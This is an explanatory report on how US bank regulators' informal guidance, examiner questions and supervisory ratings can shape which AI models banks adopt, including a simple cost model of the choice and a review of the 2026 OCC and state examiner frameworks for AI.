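# Can informal guidance and supervisory pressure decide which AI models regulated firms use?

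## What is informal steering, and how does it differ from a rule?

Informal steering is a government agency's use of influence over private firms without issuing a binding rule or order. The agency may publish guidance, a statement of its views or recommended practices that has no legal force of its own. It may also ask questions during an inspection, call executives to a meeting, or buy (or refuse to buy) a product in a way that other customers notice. A binding rule is a regulation with the force of law. In the United States, an agency normally has to publish a draft and take public comments before adopting one.

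Banks make a good test case because their supervisors inspect them regularly, talk to their managers in private and hold severe legal powers in reserve. Banks also use AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding tools, and often get them from outside suppliers. No US banking rule requires them to choose a particular supplier, but officials may still influence the choice. How much they can do so is disputed. Since autumn 2026 the US administration has called AI "super intelligence", or "SI", and bank regulators now use that term in their documents.

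### Seven instruments and whom they bind

The strongest instrument is Section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which lets federal agencies act against a bank that engages in an "unsafe or unsound practice", a phrase Congress never defined. They can also act against "institution-affiliated parties", chiefly a bank's directors, officers and employees. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, set out the penalties in the Federal Register (2026) when they published a new rule on the subject. A bank or an individual who recklessly engages in such a practice can owe up to $25,000 a day (the statutory figure before inflation adjustments) if the practice is part of a pattern of misconduct, causes more than a minimal loss or brings the wrongdoer a gain. The FDIC can also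 end a bank's deposit insurance, which few banks would survive.

Binding rules fill in the detail. One example is Regulation W, the Federal Reserve's rule on dealings between a bank and its affiliates. A bank that breaks it has violated the law, and regulators can take enforcement action on that ground alone. Other rules bind the regulators instead. In April 2026 the OCC and the FDIC barred themselves from criticising or penalising a bank over "reputation risk", roughly the danger that public disapproval of its customers or activities will hurt it. They announced the rule in the OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026). This is a binding rule about informal pressure, and banks cannot break it because it places no obligations on them, as lawyers explained in the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk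 Final Rule* (2026).

An enforceable order applies the law to a named recipient. Suppose a bank keeps making badly underwritten loans, which the OCC and the FDIC give as an example of a practice that may be unsafe or unsound. Its supervisor can serve a cease-and-desist order on the bank or the people responsible. Only they have to obey it, and they can be fined simply for disobeying.

Regulators cannot fine a firm for ignoring guidance. In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced their main guidance on model risk management (how a bank tests, approves and monitors the quantitative models it relies on, such as credit scores). According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new text contains no enforceable standards, and non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The new guidance also excludes agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves)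 and generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), including the large language models that banks now buy.

The promise not to punish is older than that document. The OCC (2021) confirmed in a rule that supervisory guidance lacks the force and effect of law. Other regulators adopted matching rules the same day, and the ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Issue Final Rules Clarifying Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) quotes their commitment not to criticise banks for departing from guidance. But in the next sentence of the quotation they add that guidance "outlines supervisory expectations". Supervisory expectations are what examiners look for in practice, whether or not any rule requires it, so a bank that knows them has a reason to meet them. Courts have their own tests for when an agency has relied too heavily on guidance.

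An examiner's question is a more personal form of informal steering. A bank must open its records to examiners, but no law penalises it for giving an answer that an examiner dislikes. On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, with the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) as the covering bulletin. An examiner who follows it might ask which actions a bank lets an AI agent take. The OCC (2026) explains in the framework that this could matter more than the technology's sophistication, since a simple agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Banks can read the framework too, but it sets no supervisory expectations for them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

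Officials can steer firms in private meetings without any legal text. On April 7, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several of the largest US banks to the Treasury at short notice to discuss Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic that could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. The officials wanted banks to know about the danger and take precautions, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, then confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. The law set no penalty for missing the meeting, or for attending and changing nothing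 afterward.

Finally, a purchasing decision governs what the government buys and, through contract terms, what its contractors may do. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in the week of the Treasury meeting a federal appeals court declined to pause the label for the time being. A contractor that ignores a purchasing condition can lose government business. A bank that sells nothing to the Pentagon can ignore the condition without legal penalty, though it may still take the label as a judgment on the supplier.

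### How bank supervision works

Several agencies supervise American banks. The OCC, a bureau of the Treasury, charters and supervises national banks and federal savings associations. The FDIC insures deposits and supervises state-chartered banks that have not joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Reserve supervises those that have joined, as well as the holding companies that own banks. State agencies charter and examine state banks, so those banks have both a state and a federal supervisor. A large banking group may hear from the OCC about its national bank and from the Federal Reserve about the parent company, even when both use the same AI system.

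Two banks can have similar protection from their examiners, one under a regulation and the other under a policy that the agency could withdraw more easily. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule on unsafe or unsound practices that the OCC and the FDIC completed in August 2026, but it adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). It had also removed reputation risk from its examinations in June 2025, but by April 2026 it had only proposed making that change binding.

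An examination is a supervisor's regular, confidential inspection of a bank. Examiners go through records, question staff and judge the bank's finances and management. They then rate the bank under a system called CAMELS, after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Each component and the bank as a whole get a score from 1 (best) to 5. Supervisors use the ratings to identify banks that need closer attention. A bank's handling of AI would most naturally affect the management score.

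On December 4, 2026, the FFIEC (2026), a council through which federal and state supervisors coordinate their examinations, finished its first comprehensive overhaul of the CAMELS ratings in 30 years. Its members want the scores to depend more on matters that materially affect a bank's financial condition. But the council can only recommend the change, and OCC examiners will keep using the old system until the OCC adopts a new one, as Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026) reported.

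Supervisory criticism is an examiner's formal finding that a bank must correct something. It usually takes the form of a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), which carries no fine and involves no court. Under the August 2026 rule, in force since November 2, OCC and FDIC examiners may issue an MRA on only two grounds, summarised in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). The first is an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law. The second is conduct that departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and that either has materially harmed the bank's financial condition or could reasonably be expected to materially harm it or threaten the deposit insurance fund. For lesser weaknesses, an examiner may offer a "supervisory observation", and the bank decides how to respond.

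An examiner's low opinion of a bank's AI supplier would therefore not be enough to support an MRA. The examiner would have to show that the choice was imprudent and connect it to material financial harm, or identify a law the bank had broken. But the OCC and the FDIC declined to list the generally accepted standards of prudent operation, leaving them to examiners' judgement "based on objective facts and sound reasoning". Because generative AI is so new, examiners have little settled practice to draw on.

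A main dispute over the rule was how much force MRAs have in practice. The American Action Forum (2026), a think tank, described MRAs as informal communications that "often operate as de facto mandates". One commenter on the draft complained that heavy use of MRAs had moved regulatory decisions from public rulemaking to private supervision, one bank at a time. Opponents of the rule replied that examiners need room to act early, and that in the 2008 financial crisis regulations could not keep up with changes in banks' products. Both sides assume that banks respond to MRAs, but they disagree about whether this power is a good thing.

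Supervisors can also show displeasure without issuing an MRA. The April rule on reputation risk lists what counts as adverse action. According to Goodwin's *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk* (2026), the list runs from spoken feedback and negative remarks in an examination report to a lower rating, a refused application and a capital requirement above the minimum. A bank that hopes to buy a competitor next year, for example, has to consider that its application could be refused.

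Almost all of this happens in private. Lawyers call the material confidential supervisory information, which Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) defines as examination records and correspondence protected by the bank examination privilege. The OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026) justifies the secrecy by arguing that effective supervision depends on frank exchange with banks. With certain exceptions, a bank needs the OCC's prior approval to disclose such material, and current regulations suggest that unauthorised disclosure could bring criminal penalties. In summer 2026 the OCC and the FDIC proposed letting banks share more of it with affiliates, service providers and merger partners. The OCC also proposed releasing certain older material.

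Informal steering is hard to study. If an examiner advised a bank last month to drop a particular AI model, the public would probably not hear of it. The evidence comes mostly from what agencies publish, what firms choose to say and what people leak to reporters.

### What an agency might influence

An agency could try to affect whether a bank uses AI at all, which tasks it gives to AI, what controls it puts around the system, or whose model it buys. The OCC's framework for examiners touches on all four. The OCC states that it "supports the reasonable adoption" of AI. One of the framework's sixteen components covers tasks, through defined purpose and permitted use. Most of the others concern controls, including human oversight, data governance, privacy, cybersecurity, testing and performance monitoring. Only one, on third-party and vendor risk, covers suppliers.

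Most official texts also emphasize controls. The April guidance on quantitative models, for instance, covers validation, monitoring and governance, and treats vendors' products mainly as further things to validate. Regulators have written least about the choice of supplier, which is the central question about informal steering. Evidence about controls cannot simply be used as evidence about suppliers, because a supervisor can want a human to approve every loan without choosing between OpenAI and Google.

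### Towards a model, away from it, or by accident

Officials can steer a firm towards a model or away from it, and Anthropic's position in April 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell which they are doing. The Pentagon's label pushed firms away from the company. At the Treasury meeting, officials warned bankers about what attackers might do with Anthropic's Mythos or similar models. This could look like a second push away from Anthropic, but some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was systemic risk, unconnected with the administration's quarrel with the company. JPMorgan was already among the few firms to which Anthropic had given access to Mythos so that they could strengthen their defences. After the meeting, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell treated the warning as a reason to consider using such models, advising companies to assess whether leading AI models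 could improve their own cybersecurity. That was a private firm's advice, and no official is on record as telling the banks to buy anything.

Steering can also happen unintentionally, when a control that names no supplier is easier for some suppliers to satisfy than for others. The most likely route is third-party risk management, a bank's procedures for vetting and monitoring outside suppliers. Federal regulators proposed new guidance on this in September 2026. Banks would remain liable under it for what their service providers do when performing regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The proposal is non-binding and open for comment until December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). But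 a bank that is liable for its supplier's mistakes will want to know a lot about the supplier, and some suppliers disclose little. Campbell (2026), in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, reported that regulators complained that core providers, the companies whose software runs banks' accounts and payments, sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt their due diligence.

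AI suppliers could differ in the same way. If a bank insists that every supplier document how it tested its model and give notice before changing it, a large company with a compliance department will find that easier than a start-up. An open-weight model, which a bank can download and run on its own machines, would easily meet a requirement to keep customer data in-house, but it would struggle to meet one for contractual guarantees because there may be no supplier to sign them.

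## How can an expectation that nobody must obey change what a bank buys?

In October 2026 three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks about their use of advanced AI models, including whether they used Chinese-developed technology (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, 2026). An examiner cannot fine a bank for answering yes. But a bank that was about to adopt a Chinese model might now choose another one, because it thinks examiners are now more likely to criticize it and knows that criticism is expensive.

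### From a question to a purchase

Suppose a bank's programmers want to use a Chinese open-weight model, and an examiner asks the bank about such models. The risk and legal staff have to draft the answer, and they will wonder why the examiner asked. The regulators may only be counting users, or they may be preparing to object. Because the staff cannot tell which, they think it more likely than before that an examiner will criticise the bank over the model.

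The same staff usually have a say in whether the bank may use the model. They can ask for another security test, a plan for replacing the model at short notice, or approval from a more senior committee. These requests might stretch the approval process from two months to six without anyone rejecting the model, and the programmers may settle for one that the bank has already approved.

Outsiders see little of this, but a 2026 opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, offers some support. It argues that rigidly applying the 2011 guidance on quantitative models to large language models created uncertainty about compliance and slowed deployment, though it gives no figures for the delay. The article warns that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors such systems, although the April 2026 guidance does not cover them.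 Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also argued that banks still have to deal with the risks. If so, a bank's staff must answer much the same questions with less official guidance.

Law firms quickly tell their clients about new supervisory rules. The OCC and the FDIC announced their rule on supervisory criticism on August 27, 2026. Crowell & Moring sent clients an alert on September 2, and Orrick published *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) two days later. Even when the OCC had only mentioned that it was reviewing its expectations and guidance on AI, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) advised banks to "pay close attention".

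The advice can reach firms that no examiner has questioned. On June 12, 2026, Reuters reported that AI now came up in every bank examination. The same day, *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) discussed what this might mean for mortgage brokers, since federal regulators' new concerns tend to appear in other examinations soon afterward. Sexton quoted a lawyer, Peter Idziak, who thinks brokers should hold an AI agent to the same standard as a human employee.

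Software vendors also urge caution. CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026), a vendor's blog post, warned banks not to take the exclusion of AI from the April guidance as a "green light". A vendor has products to sell, and a law firm is unlikely to lose a client by recommending too much caution, so the advice may be more cautious than the regulators intended. Not all of the advice urges caution, however. The alerts about the August rule told banks that examiners had less power to criticise them. In July the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said that low-risk uses of AI should be regulated more lightly, as Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026).

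Finally, banks may copy each other. A bank that sees a rival drop a model may suspect that the rival's examiners objected, and confidentiality rules make it hard to find out. There is little public evidence of such copying. JPMorganChase blocked its Hong Kong staff from using Anthropic's Claude in June 2026, two months after Goldman Sachs made a similar move (Crosman, 2026, *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude*). But the two banks could have been responding separately to the same problem, which may not have come from a bank supervisor.

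### Why criticism is expensive

Baer (2019), testifying to the Senate Banking Committee for the banking industry, pointed out that an examination report is not legally an enforcement action. The report can still cost a bank a lot of money, mainly through the CAMELS ratings.

When regulators created those ratings in 1979, a poor score had no legal consequences, according to Phillips in *Litigating Supervisory Ratings*. Later laws and regulations added some. For example, a banking group that wants to own other kinds of financial company needs a 1 or 2 at each of its banks, both overall and for management. A serious enough problem with AI could in principle lower the management score and put the group's ownership of those companies at risk. The FDIC also charges banks with worse ratings more for deposit insurance.

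A bank that plans to grow has even more to lose. Ratings can affect whether regulators let it merge, open branches or otherwise expand, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026). They also affect how quickly regulators review its applications and how often examiners visit (Manatt, *FFIEC Proposes Revisions to CAMELS Rating System*). If a group falls below a satisfactory condition, the Federal Reserve can make it ask for written approval before starting any new activity.

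Small findings also add up. Lucas Beirne, a lawyer at Cravath, Swaine & Moore, writes in *Challenging Banking Agency Examination Results* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that, under the Federal Reserve's manual for examiners, a large number of open MRAs may be reason enough for an enforcement action. A bank that already has many will be keen to avoid another over a coding tool.

In *Bank Supervision and Administrative Law*, Tarullo described supervision as an iterative relationship between banks and supervisors. A bank that wins an argument with its supervisor about an AI model this year will need the same agency's goodwill next year, when examiners decide which parts of the bank's business to look at most closely.

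For the same reason, banks have rarely fought their supervisors. American Banker's *Banks' Increasing Willingness to Sue Their Regulators Might Backfire* (2024) noted that such lawsuits had once been almost unheard of but were becoming more common, so "Banks Never Sue", a heading in a law review article by Zaring (2023), is now a little too strong. Most of these lawsuits concern published rules, though, and a supervisory rating is harder to challenge. In *Builders Bank v. FDIC* (2017), a federal appeals court accepted that a rating's effect on insurance premiums gave a bank a real stake in the dispute. But it also thought that assigning a rating was probably not a final decision, and courts can usually review only final decisions.

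Banks can appeal within the agency instead, but few do. Beirne said this is because they fear retaliation and expect to lose. Some do win. In 2023 the FDIC withdrew a finding that a bank had broken the rules on lending to its own chairman. In February 2026 the OCC proposed changes to its appeals process, partly because it worried that banks were not appealing for fear of harming their relationship with the agency.

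Regulators have recently made criticism less likely. The August rule is meant to make examiners put material financial risks ahead of problems with policies, process and documentation, according to the OCC (2026). Many complaints about AI would be about the latter. In May 2026 the FFIEC also proposed reducing the influence of the management score on the overall CAMELS rating, according to Debevoise's *What the FFIEC’s Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026).

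A careful bank might not relax yet. Beirne expects examiners to take time to change their habits. The policy could also change back. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap the new limits because of the risks from AI. A bank that builds its software around a model today may still be using that software under the next administration.

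### A simple choice rule

A short formula shows how these pressures can change a decision. For each model, the bank works out

V − C − qS

and picks the model with the highest result. V is the model's value to the bank, and C is the cost of controlling it, including tests, legal review and delay. The probability that a supervisor will criticise the bank for using it is q, as the bank sees it. S is what the criticism would cost.

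The following numbers are invented. Model A is an American model that the bank would rent from its developer, with V = 10 and C = 2. Model B is a cheaper foreign open-weight model, with V = 11 and C = 2.5. At first, the bank sees a 5% chance of criticism with either model, and criticism would cost it 20, so the expected loss is 1. Model A is then worth 10 − 2 − 1 = 7.0 and Model B is worth 11 − 2.5 − 1 = 7.5, so the bank chooses B.

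Then an examiner asks whether the bank uses foreign models.

| Situation | q for A | q for B | S | Net value of A | Net value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 5% | 5% | 20 | 7.0 | 7.5 | B |
| B seems a little riskier | 5% | 7.5% | 20 | 7.0 | 7.0 | Tie |
| B seems riskier still | 5% | 10% | 20 | 7.0 | 6.5 | A |
| A firm with no bank supervisor | 5% | 10% | 0 | 8.0 | 8.5 | B |

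Once q for Model B passes 7.5%, the bank switches to A, even though it still thinks criticism is very unlikely and B is still better value for money. A firm with no bank supervisor has S = 0 and keeps choosing B whatever examiners think, so pressure on banks could move some uses of AI to other firms.

The result depends heavily on S. If criticism cost 100, because the bank was waiting for approval of a merger, raising q for Model B by just over half a percentage point would make the bank switch. If criticism cost only 5, q would have to rise by more than ten percentage points. So the same question could change one bank's choice but not another's.

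The effect of a signal also depends on whether it is general or specific. A warning about AI in general raises q equally for both models, so B stays ahead of A. It could stop the bank from using either, but in this example q would have to exceed 42.5%. A question about foreign models raises q only for B, so even a very mild one can lead the bank to choose A.

The bank's own caution can have the same effect as a higher q. If the legal department responds to the question by demanding extra reviews, Model B's control cost might rise from 2.5 to 3.1. B's value would then fall to 6.9, and the bank would choose A even if q stayed at 5%.

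The August rule should work in the other direction. Suppose q is 5% for A and 9% for B, which makes A worth 7.0 and B 6.7. If the rule halved both probabilities, A would be worth 7.5 and B 7.6, and the bank would go back to B even if examiners disliked foreign models as much as before.

### When the bank does not know what the examiner wants

In practice a bank can only guess at q, because it rarely knows exactly what its examiner would object to. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) gives the standard theory of how firms respond to vague legal standards. Its main result is that vagueness can make a firm either too careful or not careful enough, even if the firm cares only about its average profit. The mathematics is in an earlier version published by the Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell,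 1985).

In their model a firm chooses how much risk to impose on others. They use the example of a railway whose sparks might set fire to nearby fields. Call the level of risk x. More risk brings the firm a benefit B(x), because it can run more trains or spend less on catching sparks, and causes expected harm L(x). The best level for society, x*, is the point where a little more risk would add exactly as much harm as benefit. A court will eventually decide how much risk was legal, but the firm has to choose x first. F(x) is the probability that the court will find the chosen level illegal. If the firm must then pay for all the harm, its expected profit is

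B(x) − F(x)L(x).

Now suppose that the firm is at x* and considers taking slightly more risk. Its expected profit changes at the rate

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*),

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which the harm and the probability of liability rise with x. The part before the minus sign is the extra harm that the firm expects to get away with, and it tempts the firm to take more risk. The part after it is the extra chance of having to pay the whole bill, and it encourages the firm to take less. If the temptation is larger, the firm under-complies. If the threat is larger, it over-complies.

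Firms are therefore likely to over-comply when a slight breach carries a large penalty and a little extra care makes punishment much less likely. Risk-averse firms are even more likely to do so. Firms are likely to under-comply when they will probably escape punishment anyway, or when extra care hardly changes their chances of being punished. Unless punishment is certain, they also under-comply when the penalty starts at zero and grows with the size of the breach, because a slight breach then carries almost no penalty. Calfee and Craswell show that a firm may over-comply even when courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient.

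They also analyse a fixed fine, which is the closest match to S in the choice rule. With S at 20, an extra check that lowers q by one percentage point is worth 0.2 to the bank. The bank will therefore pay 0.15 for it even if it prevents only 0.05 worth of harm to customers, which is over-compliance. But suppose the bank has so little idea of what its examiner wants that the same check lowers q by only a tenth of a point. The check is then worth only 0.02 to the bank, so the bank won't pay 0.04 for it, even though it would prevent 0.05 worth of harm. Some vagueness can therefore make a bank do too much, while extreme vagueness can make it do too little.

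The choice of supplier is a little different, because a bank picks a model from a list and cannot adjust that choice by degrees. If the bank has no idea which models its examiner dislikes, it has to assume the same q for all of them, and the threat of criticism will not affect which one it picks. For the threat to matter, the bank needs a clue, such as the question about Chinese technology. It could also take clues from unreliable sources, such as newspaper stories about a supplier or rumours about what other banks have dropped, and might then avoid a model that its examiner would have accepted. It might also buy the best-known model as the safe choice and test it less than it should, over-complying on the supplier and under-complying on controls.

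In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), law professors Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov found that legal vagueness hurts firms when regulators are more likely to pursue worse breaches. A firm gains nothing from being well within the law, but being far outside it makes punishment more likely. The August rule may create this situation for banks because it directs examiners to the most harmful practices. Uncertainty unrelated to a firm's own efforts, such as how many inspectors are available in a given year, does not harm a firm that cares only about average outcomes. Baker and Raskolnikov also cite a survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions, in which three quarters of the businesses said they would pay higher taxes for more clarity about acceptable tax planning.

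In September 2026 the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect AI, as Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Banks can use the published questions to prepare, though they may still have to guess which answers would count against them.

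### What the rule leaves out

The formula treats V as fixed, but a model's value depends partly on what other banks do. If a bank's competitors use Model B to approve loans in minutes, its customers may leave, and refusing B becomes more expensive. Suppose this raises B's value from 11 to 12. The bank would then keep B until q passed 12.5%. Competition can also make a model easier to refuse, since a bank loses little by avoiding a model its rivals also avoid.

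Cyber defence is a more serious omission. CrowdStrike, a security company, said in October 2026 that a hacker had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent together with Anthropic's Claude Code against South Korean banks, according to Anand and colleagues. Attackers have no examiners to satisfy, so a bank that spends six months approving a defensive tool could be exposed for those six months. Supervisors may object to that exposure as well. US regulators were asking banks, among other things, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence. A bank could take this as a warning about agents or as a hint that it ought to have some. If it is a hint, then using no AI also carries a q, and it is no longer obvious which choice is the cautious one.

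The rule also treats the bank as one person, but programmers get most of the benefit of a better model, while compliance staff get the blame if an examiner objects. A compliance officer may therefore act as if S were much higher than it is for the bank as a whole. If the bank then rejects Model B, programmers may use it anyway, without any of the controls that C was supposed to pay for. The American Banker article on model risk raises the question of whether banks know which AI tools their employees use through browser extensions and personal accounts.

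Finally, if banks all settle on the same two or three models because those seem safest to defend to an examiner, a fault in one of them could affect many banks at once. Bank supervisors are supposed to worry about this kind of danger, but each bank has reason to consider only its own risk when it chooses a model.

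## What have US bank supervisors said and asked about AI models?

Most of what US bank supervisors have published about AI is based on guidance they wrote in 2011 for the statistical formulas banks use to score borrowers and price assets. The public knows their most pointed questions about AI, including one about Chinese technology, only through unnamed sources.

### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

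The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the guidance together on April 4, 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its number in the Federal Reserve's series of supervisory letters. The FDIC adopted it in 2017.

In SR 11-7, a "model" means a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, such as a formula that predicts whether a borrower will default. The agencies wanted a model's developers to write down its purpose, its assumptions and the conditions in which it was likely to fail. People who had not built the model would then validate it by checking that the theory made sense, monitoring whether the model kept working as customers and the economy changed, and comparing its predictions with what happened. The agencies also wanted each bank to keep an inventory of its models and have internal auditors check that staff followed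 the policy. They called the principle behind these practices "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand a model well enough to find its faults and have enough independence and authority to get them fixed.

The same principles applied to models that a bank bought. The agencies advised banks to get test results and an explanation of the model's design from the supplier, and to plan for the supplier withdrawing the model.

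Large language models fit this scheme badly. A bank can check a credit score against whether the borrower later defaults, but it often has no later outcome against which to check a language model's text or code. The developer may keep the training data secret and update the model several times a year, so the version the bank validated in spring may no longer be available by autumn. A bank that took SR 11-7 literally might have found it easier to approve a small model it could inspect than the most capable ones on the market. The agencies can't have meant to favour any AI supplier, since they wrote the guidance more than a decade before banks could buy such products.

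Some readers also wrongly believed that SR 11-7 required small banks to validate every model every year. The mistake probably came from a line advising banks to review each model at least annually, which is less work than validation. The OCC did not correct it until 2025, in a bulletin for community banks. According to *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*, the agency also promised that examiners would not criticise a bank only for how often it validated its models, if the frequency suited its risks.

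The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, also treated SR 11-7 as more than advice, concluding that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, as the American Banker article on model risk noted. That law defines "rule" broadly and requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which can cancel them. The GAO's conclusion did not make SR 11-7 a binding regulation.

### The April 2026 replacement

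On April 17, 2026, the three federal agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the OCC numbered Bulletin 2026-13 and the Federal Reserve SR 26-2. They kept the main subjects, including validation, monitoring, governance and suppliers' products, but made these changes:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
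| Meaning of "model" | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates | Only complex methods; simple spreadsheet sums and fixed rules do not count |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned, though it affected how banks handled language models | Excluded |
| Consequence of ignoring it | No promise either way | No supervisory criticism |

The OCC added that the guidance may also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion line if it has many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. But most US banks are far below the line and can reasonably assume the agencies had larger banks in mind.

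The agencies' only stated reason for leaving out generative and agentic AI was that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Stanley took this as a signal that they thought definitive guidance was impractical while the technology was changing so fast. If so, banks could wait a long time for that guidance.

The promise about criticism also does not cover a bank's chatbot, because the guidance excludes it. An examiner who thinks the bank runs its chatbot dangerously can still object on general safety and soundness grounds, within the limits that the OCC and the FDIC adopted in August.

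The American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby, welcomed the new guidance because it made room for responsible innovation. The American Banker article objected that the agencies had not replaced SR 11-7 with any guidance for language models. Pape (2026) wrote in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that the agencies had "spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance" and that state attorneys general wanted Congress to go in the opposite direction. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already had tools for checking that AI systems operate safely.

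In April the agencies also said they would soon issue a request for information, a formal invitation to comment, on model risk management and banks' use of AI. It is unclear whether they did. Reuters still described the request as a plan in June. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) includes a September 11 proposal on third-party risk and several other documents from the surrounding weeks, but none of them is the promised request. If the request never appeared, the consultation on third-party risk may be the closest banks and AI suppliers have come to a formal chance to comment on these topics.

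### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC addressed the technology it had left out in April by issuing Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for its examiners rather than for banks. The OCC described it as the first guidance on how examiners should look into banks' use of AI, according to *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026). The OCC notes in the framework that its April principles apply to other kinds of AI, so the new document is more relevant to generative and agentic systems. The OCC prepared the text with the help of AI, and a person edited and approved it.

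The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear in two of them.

| Pillar | What an examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may carry out | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if its output or action is unfit for the purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
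| Control | What could prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human oversight; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | Governance and accountability; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
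| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to settle customers' complaints about card payments. An examiner might ask to see the bank's written rules for what the agent can do, such as refund up to $200, and when it has to pass a case to a person. The examiner might then ask whether the bank can undo a wrong decision, and whether an employee approves each refund in advance ("human in the loop") or watches the agent and can stop it ("human on the loop"). The bank might also have to explain which executive is responsible, how staff would cope if the agent failed on a Saturday, and what tests the supplier had run.

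The framework ends with a sample method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may consider how serious a wrong decision would be, whether it could be reversed, how independently the system acts, how sensitive its data is and what it has permission to do. The same language model could therefore be in a low tier when it summarises meetings and a high tier when it freezes accounts. Most of these factors depend on the use rather than on whose model it is. An exception is provenance, which usually means where a model and its training data came from.

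Third-party and vendor risk is the ninth component. The OCC put it under assurance, next to testing and internal audit, which suggests examiners should care mainly about the evidence a supplier can provide. But suppliers also come up in other components. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may reconsider privacy whenever it changes its model or provider. This makes switching a little harder, which favours the bank's existing supplier. Privacy also covers cross-border data processing. That could count against a service that runs on a Chinese company's servers, but not against the same company's open-weight model on the bank's own machines. Internal reports may cover "concentrations", and a bank that finds it depends on one AI company for everything might hire a second.

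The OCC does not name any AI company or country in its April bulletin or the framework's executive summary. If the framework affects which models banks choose, it will probably do so through details like these.

### The state supervisors' guide

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors had released its own guide, the "AI Supervisory Framework," seven weeks earlier, on September 16, 2026. It is meant to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The nonbank firms include many mortgage lenders and money-transfer companies, which the OCC's framework does not cover.

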